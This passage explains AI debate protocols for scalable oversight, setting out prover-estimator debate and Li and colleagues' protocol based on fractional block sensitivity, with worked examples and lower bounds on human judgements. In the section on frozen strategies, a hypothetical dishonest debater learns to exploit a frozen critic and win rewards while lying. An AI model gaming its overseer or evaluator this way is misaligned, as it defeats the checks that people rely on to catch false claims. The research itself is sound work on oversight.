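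Because Bob is built from calls to Alice, he knows whatever she can work out. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol needs some way to guarantee that Bob knows what Alice knows, such as making them similar models and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

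### Sampling a part instead of estimating it

The protocol of Li and colleagues, published in October 2026, asks less of Bob. He doesn't need to know how likely any part is to be true, only how the parts combine. Each level works as follows:

1. Alice splits the claim into q parts and states whether each is true. Under the agreed rule for combining them, her answers must imply what she said about the claim, or she loses.
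2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that part.

After d levels, the judge compares Alice's answer for the last part with a human judgement. She wins if they agree.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of parts a sensitive block if changing Alice's answers for all of them would overturn the result. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0, so that for each part, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the largest possible total weight:

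ρ = max Σ_B w_B, where Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every part i.

This is a linear program, since the total and all the limits are sums of weights. Like every linear program, it has a dual with the same optimum. The dual puts weights tᵢ on the parts instead, so that each sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and makes their sum as small as possible:

ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, where Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B, and no tᵢ is negative.

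Bob picks part i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's answer for the claim is false, the parts she got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would overturn her result. The block's total weight is at least 1, so Bob picks one of her false answers with probability at least 1/ρ. When he does, the debate continues with that answer as the new claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level.

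Each split amounts to a small zero-sum game with hidden moves. Alice chooses which parts to lie about, Bob chooses one part, and Bob wins if Alice lied about it. The first program gives Alice the best way to spread her lies, and the second gives Bob the best odds of finding one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in their July 2026 version that ρ-stability is equivalent to a fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ, so both protocols cover the same kinds of argument.

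### A majority of papers

Li and colleagues give an example in which a claim counts as true if most of the relevant papers are correct and support it. Alice lists two-thirds of the papers as doing so. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must have wrongly listed at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob samples from her list, so his chance of picking a wrongly listed paper is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4, and ρ is 4.

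With exactly 99 papers, the odds depend on how many of them Alice claims. A majority is 50, so if she claims 66 and the majority claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be false. The dual gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17.

| Papers that Alice claims as support | Fewest that must be false if the claim is false | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
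| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | At least 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | At least 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | At least 51% |

If the limit is 4, Alice loses at once if she says 50 papers support her claim, even if all 50 do. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can find an argument that stays within the limit at every level. Li and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable when every piece of evidence depends on fallible human judgement.

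Over d levels, Bob exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. An honest Alice wins every debate, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses once. Suppose d is 3 and Alice splits each claim into 99 parts at every level. The full tree ends in 99³, or 970,299, human judgements. With ρ = 4, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so 293 debates expose it with probability above 99%. At one judgement per debate and a minute per judgement, that takes about five hours of work instead of eight years.

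The saving comes from the limit on Alice's arguments. If both halves of a split have to be right, ρ is 2. After twenty splits, Bob's chance is then at least 2⁻²⁰, which is no better than the coin-flipping critic's chance in the prime-counting debate.

Bob's calculation is easy for a majority vote because all the supporting papers play the same role. For other rules, the linear program can have a separate condition for almost every one of the 2^q sets of parts, so either q has to be small or the rule needs a structure that makes the program easier to solve. The agreed rule must also be right, because if the papers share a mistake, Alice can win every debate about what they show even though the original claim is false.

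### How many judgements are unavoidable

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if human judgement is a black box. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker that sees Alice's whole tree of claims, can question her without limit, and asks the human-judgement oracle m questions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, some change in the oracle's answers reverses the truth of the main claim but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρᵈ.

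A checker that is right 99% of the time with either set of answers therefore needs at least 0.98ρᵈ questions. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, the minimum is 63 questions, and the protocol uses 293. In general, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to ρᵈ.

The proof extends the planted-yes argument. It starts from the probability that the checker queries each human judgement, and adds these probabilities up. If a liar draws blocks at random according to the weights in the first linear program, no part appears in more than 1/ρ of the draws, so some block accounts for at most 1/ρ of the sum. The liar makes each part of that block false by choosing a block inside it that accounts for at most 1/ρ of that part's share. After d levels, the judgements whose answers the liar changed account for at most 1/ρᵈ of the sum.

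This count includes both Bob's questions and the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge could settle the same dispute with a constant number of questions, but only because Bob had already worked through the whole computation, which here could mean all 970,299 judgements.

The bound also assumes that every branch of the tree ends in a different question. If they all ended in the same question, one answer would settle every branch. The black-box assumption is harder to judge. Li and colleagues don't expect the methods behind IP = PSPACE to apply to human judgement, but they leave open whether a weaker departure from the black-box assumption would help.

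### Which strategies can stay frozen

In both protocols, honest answers and suitable arguments protect Alice against any strategy Bob uses. Developers could therefore freeze an honest Alice, and even publish her strategy, without weakening completeness. Bob's position differs between the protocols. The third row of this table is inferred from the theorems, since neither paper analyses a frozen Bob.

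| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against false claims | For each Alice, some Bob limits her average payoff | One rule for Bob exposes any false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ |
| What Bob must know | What Alice knows about the parts | How the parts combine |
| Can developers freeze Bob and keep training Alice? | Not safely | Yes, if Bob applies his rule to each new split |

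A hypothetical case shows what can go wrong in the first protocol. Suppose the Alice who claims that composite numbers are prime always splits the search into four equally likely ranges. A Bob who gives every range a 3/4 chance of being clear does well against her. Developers then freeze this Bob and train Alice further. She learns to make the first range so short that the judge can search it completely, and to put nearly everything else in the fourth. Bob still gives the first range a 3/4 chance. Alice calls this too low and gains 1/4, whereas an honest answer to a question with a stable argument might earn 1/16. The theorem still guarantees that a good Bob exists against the new Alice, but he is not the Bob the developers froze.

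Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training had worked. This relies on Bob being close to his best reply. Freezing Bob would also make the payoff an unreliable measure, because a high payoff can instead mean that Alice has found his weakness. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, which in effect freezes Alice for short periods while Bob catches up.

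In the second protocol, Bob's rule doesn't depend on anything he has learned about Alice. If the rule for combining parts is simple enough, developers could write it as ordinary code, and a judge with enough time could follow it without a second debater. However long Alice trained against Bob's rule, a false claim would still be exposed with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. But with ρ = 4 and d = 3, a lying Alice could still win as many as 63 debates out of 64, so developers would have to reward her on the outcome of many debates to make lying clearly worse than honesty.

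Bob can keep the same rule permanently, but he has to choose which paper to check after Alice makes her claims. If he announced beforehand that he would check paper 12, Alice could tell the truth about paper 12 and lie about 17 others. Choosing early but in secret would still offer some protection. If Bob drew one of the 99 papers at random before seeing which ones Alice claimed, he would have a 17/99 chance, or about 17%, of picking one of the 17 false ones, instead of 26%. He could get the full 26% by sealing only his random numbers in advance and using them after seeing which papers she claimed.

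Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy than when Bob has to keep adapting to Alice. But their argument is theoretical, and a debater still has to learn a dominant strategy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who don't know the judge's rule and learn about it only from one verdict per debate, without seeing the correct answers.

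In some problems of this kind, cooperating debaters can learn the correct answers after a constant number of mistakes, but opposing debaters can't learn them at all. The judge's errors can also do more harm than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each example and can eventually keep its error rate close to the rate of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems in which k wrong verdicts cause every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k times the number it would make with a perfect judge.
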